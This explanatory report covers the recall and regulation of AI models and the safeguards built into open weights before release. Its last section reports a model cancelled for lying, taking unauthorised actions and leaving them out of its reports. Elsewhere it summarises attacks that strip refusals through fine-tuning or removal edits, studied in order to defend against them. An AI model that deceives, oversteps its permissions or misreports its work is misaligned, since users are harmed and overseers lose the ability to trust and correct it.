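404 Media concluded that WizardLM-2 "effectively can never be removed from the internet". This is probably true, but a takedown can still reduce the number of people who use a model.

The available download figures don't show how large that effect is. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 6 million downloads from Runway's page in the month before its removal, according to a count cited by IEEE Spectrum. Many of these were probably automatic requests. A program that fetched the model every hour would make 720 requests in a 30-day month, so about 8,300 such programs could produce the entire total. The archive page on Hugging Face showed only 3 downloads in a month, but it is one obscure page among many. A proper test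 would compare the total downloads of all copies before and after the takedown. It would also need a similar model that nobody withdrew for comparison, since old image generators lose users anyway.

There is better evidence that takedowns cause inconvenience. Programs that downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's page could no longer get it there. In the post *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned users of a related model to switch to another copy. A programmer can switch by changing one line of code, but someone following an old tutorial may give up or choose a newer model.

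That inconvenience mostly affects people with no particular reason to want the withdrawn model. Stanford had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images, and newer versions had stricter filtering, so someone who wanted to make such images had a strong reason to keep looking for a copy of 1.5.

Takedowns are more useful when large platforms cooperate. Thiel did not expect Stable Diffusion 1.5 to disappear completely. He told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", especially versions that people often use to make abusive images. Copies would remain in less accessible places, where fewer people would come across them. But Civitai's response shows that platforms may refuse.

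Hosting companies have the most influence over very large models. If the main hosts had dropped the biggest version of WizardLM-2, most people would have had no practical way to use it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so its users don't need a host.

Taking down a model's official page can also remove the place where users learn about the model's faults and find a replacement. A developer could instead delete the weights but leave the page up, with an explanation of the problem and a link to a safer version. People who already have the old model would then have some chance of finding out what is wrong with it.

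### Who fixes a model when its maker has gone?

If the maker of a hosted model closes, the model stops working unless another company takes over the weights and the servers. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models, but only for as long as the company exists.

An open-weight model keeps working, but its users have to arrange any repairs themselves. Users can be left in a similar position even while the companies involved still exist. Runway was no longer maintaining Stable Diffusion 1.5 when it removed the model. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing to train it, told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained that version. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down.

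Outsiders sometimes repair a model. Hugging Face, for example, encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, which detects and suppresses inappropriate images. But outsiders have no list of the people using the old model, so they can only publish a fix and hope that users find it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, can email their API customers before a shutdown. The platforms that host the most popular copies can help more, by putting a warning and a link to the repaired version on every download page.

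## Can a government order a released model changed or recalled?

EU authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI product, and the European Commission can request the same for a general-purpose model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. Such orders can shut down a hosted model but can't remove copies of an open-weight model that other people hold.

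### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, and for the models they run on, such as GPT-6 Astra.

National authorities deal with systems. Under Article 79 of the Act, an authority must investigate a system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and give the company no more than 15 working days to do so. If the company doesn't, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. Other EU countries then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans.

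The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and gave the European AI Office, part of the Commission, these powers over many of the best-known systems. The office now supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. If a company ignores an order, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion, that would be up to about €137,000 a day.

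Under Article 93, the Commission may also "request" that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission needs evidence of "serious and substantiated concern" before it requests a new safeguard, but Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. The Commission intends to try technical discussions with developers first, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

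Article 20 also requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to act without waiting for an order. If a company has reason to think its system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. But the 2026 regulation postponed this duty.

| Who acts | What they can or must do | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
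| National authorities, or the AI Office for the systems it supervises | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall | AI systems that break the Act's rules | 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission | Request new safeguards, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | General-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| The company itself | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices |

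The rules for high-risk systems don't cover a system that was already on the market when they took effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. This gives companies a reason not to change old systems. A company that rebuilds an old hiring tool to make it safer might bring the whole tool under the new rules. A small repair, such as a stricter filter, probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't define exactly what would.

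### Do older models have to be retrained?

Developers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission. The deadline comes too late to affect some of these models. OpenAI, for example, plans to close the last API snapshots of GPT-4o in January 2027.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't require a developer to retrain an older model, or make it "unlearn" material, if this is impossible. Unlearning means changing the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. The exemption also applies if information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. The developer must disclose and justify these gaps in its copyright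 policy and its public summary of the training data.

This rule is sensible for past choices about data, since retraining from scratch could cost as much as the original training. But it does not give providers general permission to leave a dangerous model unchanged. The Commission can still use Article 93 if an older model poses a systemic risk, though it may have to wait until the model's compliance date.

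### What would it mean to recall a file?

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies after deployers have received the system, and is any measure meant to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. The provider is the company that offers the system under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses the system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

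The provider of a hosted system can both withdraw and recall it by switching it off. For a downloaded model, a withdrawal could mean deleting the official page and asking platforms such as Hugging Face to remove other copies. A recall could mean telling every known business user to stop running the model. Having users return the file would achieve nothing, because they can keep a copy.

Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a developer might comply by taking every practical step even if many copies survive. The definition of recall also leaves out copies used at home by private individuals, who aren't deployers. Both definitions are written for systems, so it is unclear exactly what the Commission could demand under Article 93, which applies the same words to models.

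Article 79 also lets an authority give orders to distributors and deployers, as well as to the developer. It could, for example, tell a European hosting company to stop offering a chatbot built on the model. This would be especially useful if the developer were outside the EU or had shut down.

### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies, as Jarovsky explains. The European Commission states that the Act's bans apply to all AI systems, regardless of when they came onto the market.

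Supplying a system intended for making such images is illegal. Supplying any other system is illegal only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images with it, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, filters, abuse detection and cleaning the training data among the possible measures.

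The duty to correct reported misuse addresses Grok's failure in January 2026, when xAI restricted one route to the image tools and left others open. But much of what Grok produced might still be legal under the ban, which covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover editing a photograph of an adult to put her in a bikini. Reuters didn't request full nudity when it tested Grok, so its tests don't show whether Grok would have broken the ban.

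The ban requires less of open-source developers after release. If people get around the safeguards, a developer has to take only the corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. It might publish a safer version, stop offering the old one and ask platforms to remove derivatives made to digitally undress people, but it wouldn't have to delete copies it can't reach.

The model's original safeguards matter more, because they must withstand foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. A filter that users can turn off by deleting one line of code would probably fail. A developer that had removed sexual images from the training data, so that users would have to retrain the model, would have a better defence. But the regulation doesn't define "significant", and many users would download an add-on that someone else had trained. Regulators or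 courts will have to decide whether using one counts as a significant modification.

A developer that publishes only weights could also argue that it hasn't supplied an AI system. The Commission's guidelines on marking AI output exempt bare open-source weights for this reason, and the same reasoning might apply here.

The rules for users also have a gap. A business that uses a model to make these images breaks the ban, even if the model is legal for other purposes. Someone who makes them at home for personal reasons is not a deployer, so the ban probably doesn't apply, although criminal law may still apply.

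### Who is responsible for an altered model?

If someone fine-tunes an open-weight image generator to undress people and sells it as an app, that person is the app's provider. The app is illegal because of its purpose, whatever safeguards the original model had. Under the ban, the original developer is responsible only for what people can do with its release without significant technical modification.

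A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must still give the new provider documentation, information about known faults and technical access, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Even when one does, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to Mayer Brown.

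Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. Training compute for a given model grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so someone modifying Llama 2 would need about 670 billion tokens to reach a third of the original compute. Fine-tuning on 1 million tokens would use less than a six-hundred-thousandth of that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training.

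Gomes calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous changes are too small to trigger any duties for the people who make them. Lowering the threshold would be a poor solution, since it would also cover thousands of people who adapt models to a language or a smaller computer. A rule based on what a change does to a model's safeguards would be better targeted, but to apply it, regulators would have to test the altered model and find out who altered it, which is difficult when people publish anonymously.

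### US orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further than asking companies to correct a model. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, a California company whose Ever app stored people's photos. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was already on and they couldn't turn it off.

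Everalbum also combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology for business customers. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' consent, and any models and algorithms it had developed with Ever users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep much of what it had gained from them, because it wouldn't have changed the weights of models already trained on them.

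The FTC used the same remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms developed from its face recognition images, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

This remedy works when a company and a few known partners hold every copy of the data and models. If Everalbum had published its model weights, the settlement would have bound Everalbum but not the people who had downloaded them. These cases also depended on how companies collected or used personal data. A model can be dangerous even if its developer obtained all the data properly, and the FTC would then need different grounds to act.

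The US government can also force a hosted model offline without ordering its deletion, as it did in June 2026 with export controls on Claude Fable 5. Such controls would do little about weights that are already public.

### Laws in California and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't give the state power to recall a model. Another state law, the California AI Transparency Act, applies when a licensee changes a large developer's image, video or audio generator so that it can no longer mark its output. Once the developer learns of the change, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Further use is then unlawful, but the licensee's copy still works.

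The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 targets intimate images rather than the models that make them. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Removal can help victims even if nobody knows which model made the image, but it doesn't stop the model from making another.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, explicitly require providers to change models that produce illegal content. Under Article 14, a provider that finds such content must stop generating and distributing it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to both open and closed models. But they regulate services offered to the public in China, so a company may have to correct its own chatbot while some downloaded copies of the underlying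 model remain unchanged.

### Should open-weight developers have duties after release?

If a law required every developer to be able to recall its models, nobody could legally publish weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models should therefore stay closed. They argue that developers should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce the risks enough. If a model isn't tested before release, people might not discover that it can help with a serious attack until thousands have downloaded it. The EU's code for general-purpose models already encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards, documentation and warnings before release.

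Gomes argues that restricting open weights could make the world less safe by pushing people towards unsupervised services and suppliers. It would also make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offer the graphics processors used for AI. Elsewhere, a small open-weight model on an ordinary server may be the only practical way to run AI locally.

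The argument about dependence is stronger than the evidence that restrictions backfire. Gomes points to the smuggling of at least $160 million in Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures what happens when a developer keeps a powerful model's weights private. Gomes's preferred alternative, building checks into the chips that run AI, would also take years to reach most computers and not cover the older chips already in use.

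Restrictions could also hold back safety research. The studies of durable watermarks, policy patches and repairs for lost refusals all required researchers to change a model's weights. Most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a rule limited to the most capable models would have barely affected this work. But it would stop independent researchers from checking whether the same methods work on the strongest models, unless developers gave them private access.

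The EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Open publication stays legal because developers don't have to make impossible corrections, but this also lets a developer reduce its later duties by giving up control of its model. To avoid rewarding that choice, regulators would have to expect more before release from an open-weight developer than from one that can still switch its model off.

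## What has to be built into open weights before release?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to decide what information to keep out of the model, make its refusals as hard to remove as possible, and test what the model can do after someone removes them. The most durable protection so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This can add less than 1% to the computing needed for training, but someone who has the missing material may be able to put it back for under $100.

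Developers can build in three kinds of protection. Filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Tamper-resistant training and some direct edits to the weights are meant to stop people from removing the model's refusals. A developer can still apply unlearning or harden the refusals on its own copy after release, but anyone who has already downloaded the unprotected version can keep using it. Filtering has to come even earlier, because adding it after training means training a new model from scratch.

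### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Several large developers say they filter their training data, but few explain what they remove or how they check the result. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) does both. The researchers, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to produce language models that know little about the biology behind biological weapons. Their filter worked like this:

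1. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers on worrying topics and listed the technical terms in them. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which to remove.

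In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either the full data or a filtered version. The most compute-intensive filter used 0.83% as much computing as the training itself. A developer that decided to filter only after training would have to repeat the whole run, which takes about 120 times as much computing as that filter.

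The table shows the models' scores on general tests and on questions about biological threats, where guessing gives 25%. These questions are harmless in themselves but cover related knowledge. The model sees all four answers together in the multiple-choice version and rates each one separately in the harder version.

| Training data | Threat questions, multiple choice | Threat questions, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
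|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then classifier for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect clues in the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Filtering had little effect on general ability.

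These models were fairly weak, however. The experiment can't rule out that a stronger model could work out some of the missing facts from what it does know.

Removing only part of the training data on a dangerous subject may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini. That hosted model has similar general ability and was trained without the reduction.

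Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, to help with a pathogen, but not to be abusive or go along with a harmful request.

### How much fine-tuning can a filtered model withstand?

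O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on relevant papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtering stayed effective far longer than safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, so a company could adapt a filtered model to its own work without accidentally making it more dangerous.

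But 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the dataset they used for their attacks and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous data would probably be even harder to get.

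Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the difference grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Viral protein sequences are available in public databases, so a filter that removes them provides much less protection than one that removes material few people could collect.

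People can also get around a filter without fine-tuning, by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. An AI agent with a search tool could find such papers by itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a single fact in an abstract, but less reassuring for a capable model that can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan.

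A second protection, circuit breaking, reduced this weakness. It trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its activations while harmless material leaves them unchanged. Models with both protections were much worse at using the supplied abstracts. But no combination of protections worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### Removing knowledge after training

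Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that text on a dangerous subject produces meaningless activations. It is also designed to preserve the activations for other subjects. The model then does badly on questions about the dangerous subject.

Unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, reports that researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports somewhat greater resistance, with the best methods withstanding several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Either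 way, unlearning protects against people who only write prompts but gives hardly any protection against people who can train the model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got better results by suppressing knowledge while the model was still learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data, then took one reverse step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. A reverse step adjusts the weights to make the next token in a document less likely, whereas an ordinary step makes it more likely.

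They measured how many tokens of medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one. The table compares this with filtering alone.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1 | 1.3 times as many | 3.1 times as many |
| 224 million | 1 | 1.4 times as many | 4.1 times as many |
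| 521 million | 1 | 1.4 times as many | 13.5 times as many |
| 1.03 billion | 1 | 1.5 times as many | 20.4 times as many |

The growing advantage is promising, but for the largest model, 20 times as many tokens is still only about 2.1 million, or roughly 0.01% of its training text. The method also did some damage to knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, though much less than to knowledge of medicine. Nobody yet knows whether the advantage keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

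Teaching a model false facts seems less promising. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite biology papers so that they contained errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. This often made the filtered models better at the threat questions, perhaps because they could learn how such questions and answers tend to look even from false papers.

### What do scientists and defenders lose?

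The strongest argument against filtering is that it also removes knowledge people need for good purposes. The filter terms in *Deep Ignorance* include "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells". The strict filter removed any document with two such terms. This was more than 8% of the documents, and must have included a good deal of ordinary work on vaccines and immunity. A laboratory that relies on an open-weight model because it can't send its data to a hosted one would therefore have a worse assistant.

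One reply is that filters can become more precise. O'Brien and colleagues also built a version whose classifier removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage of training, and they regard further improvement as an ordinary engineering problem. But Tse and colleagues point out that researchers still don't know which training documents lead to which abilities. A precise filter might leave in harmless-looking material that teaches the dangerous skill.

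The better reply relies on the filter's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. A company can therefore give approved users a version connected to a restricted library of papers and give everyone else the model alone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for hosted models. A vaccine laboratory could do something similar with an open-weight model and its own collection of papers, although a few papers in a prompt are a poor substitute for broad training in virology.

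Developers might eventually be able to offer two versions of the same model. Some researchers train models so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a small group of weights. A developer could then delete those weights, publish the rest, and keep the complete model for trusted users. Tse and colleagues note that this method has worked only at small scale so far.

These replies are fairly convincing for biological weapons, because few people need the most dangerous details, but they are much weaker for cybersecurity. Repairing a vulnerability requires much the same understanding as exploiting it, and a model with no knowledge of vulnerabilities would probably write less secure code. For cybersecurity, developers of open-weight models will have to rely more on refusals and careful release.

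### Making refusals harder to remove

People can strip ordinary refusals from downloaded weights in minutes, so researchers have tried to build refusals that resist removal. In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published a method for training tamper-resistant safeguards. During training, the developer simulates an attacker by repeatedly trying to break the model's safeguards, then adjusts the weights so that the same attempt would fail.

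The early results overstated how well the method worked. O'Brien and colleagues report that two later studies found it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model's writing less fluent. One of them, by Qi and colleagues in December 2024, also found that the usual tests can make such safeguards look more durable than they are. A defence can do very well against the attack its designers expected but fail against a slightly different one.

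*TamperBench* (2026) tries to make such tests comparable by running the same set of attacks on 21 open-weight models. It reports the worst result for each model and the average over malicious attacks. The worst result matters because a determined attacker needs only one attack that works, and the average can look good even when one in ten does. The average gives an idea of how long that attacker would have to search.

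*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a newer defence that takes two minutes to apply instead of hours. People who want to remove a model's refusals with little effort must first locate the signal that produces them. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) edits a few of the weights to add a stronger, misleading signal, so the removal mostly affects this decoy and the model keeps refusing.

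After a standard removal attempt, Llama 3 8B answered 85% of harmful requests without DDO and 1.8% with it. With DDO, the share fell below 10% for all six model families in the main tests. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score dropped from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the model refused a few more harmless requests, though a further edit corrected the extra refusals.

DDO does less well against other attempts to remove a model's refusals. The next table compares it with three defences that require retraining, showing the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered after three kinds of attempt.

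| Defence | Standard attempt | Automated search | Persistent attempts (worst result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 89% | – |
| Circuit breaking | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 4% | 85% | 60% |
| RepBend | 5% | 1% | 58% |
| DDO | 2% | 18% | 65% |

All four defences do very well against the standard attempt, but ReFAT fails almost completely against an automated search, and none of the four holds up well against a persistent attacker. For the persistent attempts, Muhamed and colleagues used a version of DDO with more varied decoys. They did not test attackers who fine-tune the model, although people have used fine-tuning to defeat many earlier defences. DDO is therefore best seen as a low-effort way to stop casual removal.

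Muhamed and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had never seen the model without DDO. They suggest that platforms could apply DDO to models before distributing them, but this would do little if the original were available elsewhere. Adding a secret watermark to weights that are already public is pointless for the same reason. DDO works best when a developer applies it before the first download and never publishes the unprotected version.

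### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

If people can remove a model's refusals, testing it with them intact shows very little about the danger of publishing it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one test of knowledge relevant to biological attacks because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and made the model better at biology, it scored above human experts on the same test.

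OpenAI did this deliberately, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then did what that attacker might do, in three steps:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. Its general ability hardly changed.
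2. They trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to break into test systems.
3. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, also without its refusals.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It couldn't match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The cybersecurity version did worse than o3.

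OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This test was much more demanding than counting refusals, but it probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over its rivals, since Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way. Comparing each new model only with those already available can also miss small increases that add up. If ten successive releases each add 3% to the best available ability, every one looks harmless, but together they add 34%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also review this cumulative change periodically.

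A developer can also measure a model's safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous ability between the model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues point to the Safety Gap Toolkit for this. Dombrowski and colleagues, who published the toolkit in July 2025, found that the gap grows with model size.

Suppose a small model knows the answers to 30 out of 100 dangerous questions and a large one knows 70, and both refuse 95% of the time. With refusals, the small model gives 1.5 dangerous answers on average and the large one 3.5, so both look fairly safe. Without refusals, they give 30 and 70. The gap between answers with and without refusals is 28.5 for the small model and 66.5 for the large one. A developer that tests only a small version of its model to save money will underestimate the danger of publishing the largest. It should also consider this gap before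 deciding how large a model to train.

### Hosted access first, weights later

A developer unsure about a model can offer it on its own servers first and publish the weights later. During that time, it can watch how people misuse the model, retrain it, or decide to keep the weights private. Security teams can also use the model to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers get a copy they can alter. Tse and colleagues recommend this staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions, and no release at all for those that cross a "red line".

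Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security vulnerabilities than the company had planned, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. The model scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 24.4 for the previous version. According to Tse and colleagues, trusted security partners tested the model first, and wider access, including an API, followed. Z.ai missed its announced date for the weights and published them on 28 August.

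Z.ai said it spent the two extra weeks on safety evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That was better than publishing immediately, and missing the deadline is also mildly encouraging because it suggests that Z.ai was willing to wait for the results.

But two weeks is very little time for defenders. Many organisations take longer to install a security update, let alone search their own software for new vulnerabilities. The licence adds little protection, because it requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, which exempts nearly all hosts. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example, but some of them work for Z.ai, and they don't give results that would let outsiders judge whether the extra testing made the model safer.

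A period of hosted access before release also can't replace malicious fine-tuning tests. Users of a hosted model can try to get past its refusals, but they can't show what someone could do by retraining it, so a developer needs both kinds of evidence before publishing the weights. Giving the weights only to approved researchers is riskier than hosting the model, because one of them can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

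### Why did OpenAI cancel a model it could have patched?

Even a developer that keeps full control of its model sometimes has good reason not to release it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was dishonest and took unauthorised actions, even though it was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

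OpenAI could have released the model as a hosted product, added filters and instructions, and replaced the weights later. One likely reason it didn't is that withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose people give an AI agent a million tasks a day and it oversteps its authority in 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day. If the company needs three days to notice and correct the fault, 3,000 people may have to deal with deleted files, unwanted messages or exposed passwords, which restoring the old weights wouldn't fix.

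The usual quick fixes also work poorly against unauthorised actions. A classifier can recognise a question about nerve gas, but opening a file may be proper in one task and unauthorised in the next, so the classifier would need information about what the user had allowed. Added instructions can reduce unauthorised actions, but they leave the tendency in the weights.

Dishonesty makes a model even harder to repair after release. Users and developers often learn that something has gone wrong from the agent's own report of its work. If the agent leaves out unauthorised steps, fewer people complain, and the company may think a patch has worked when it has only made the fault less visible. Logs of the agent's actions help, but someone has to know which ones to examine.

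OpenAI also gave up fairly little by waiting. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers already had a strong model, and GPT-6.2 followed in November. A company with an older product and a rival about to overtake it would have found the same decision much harder.
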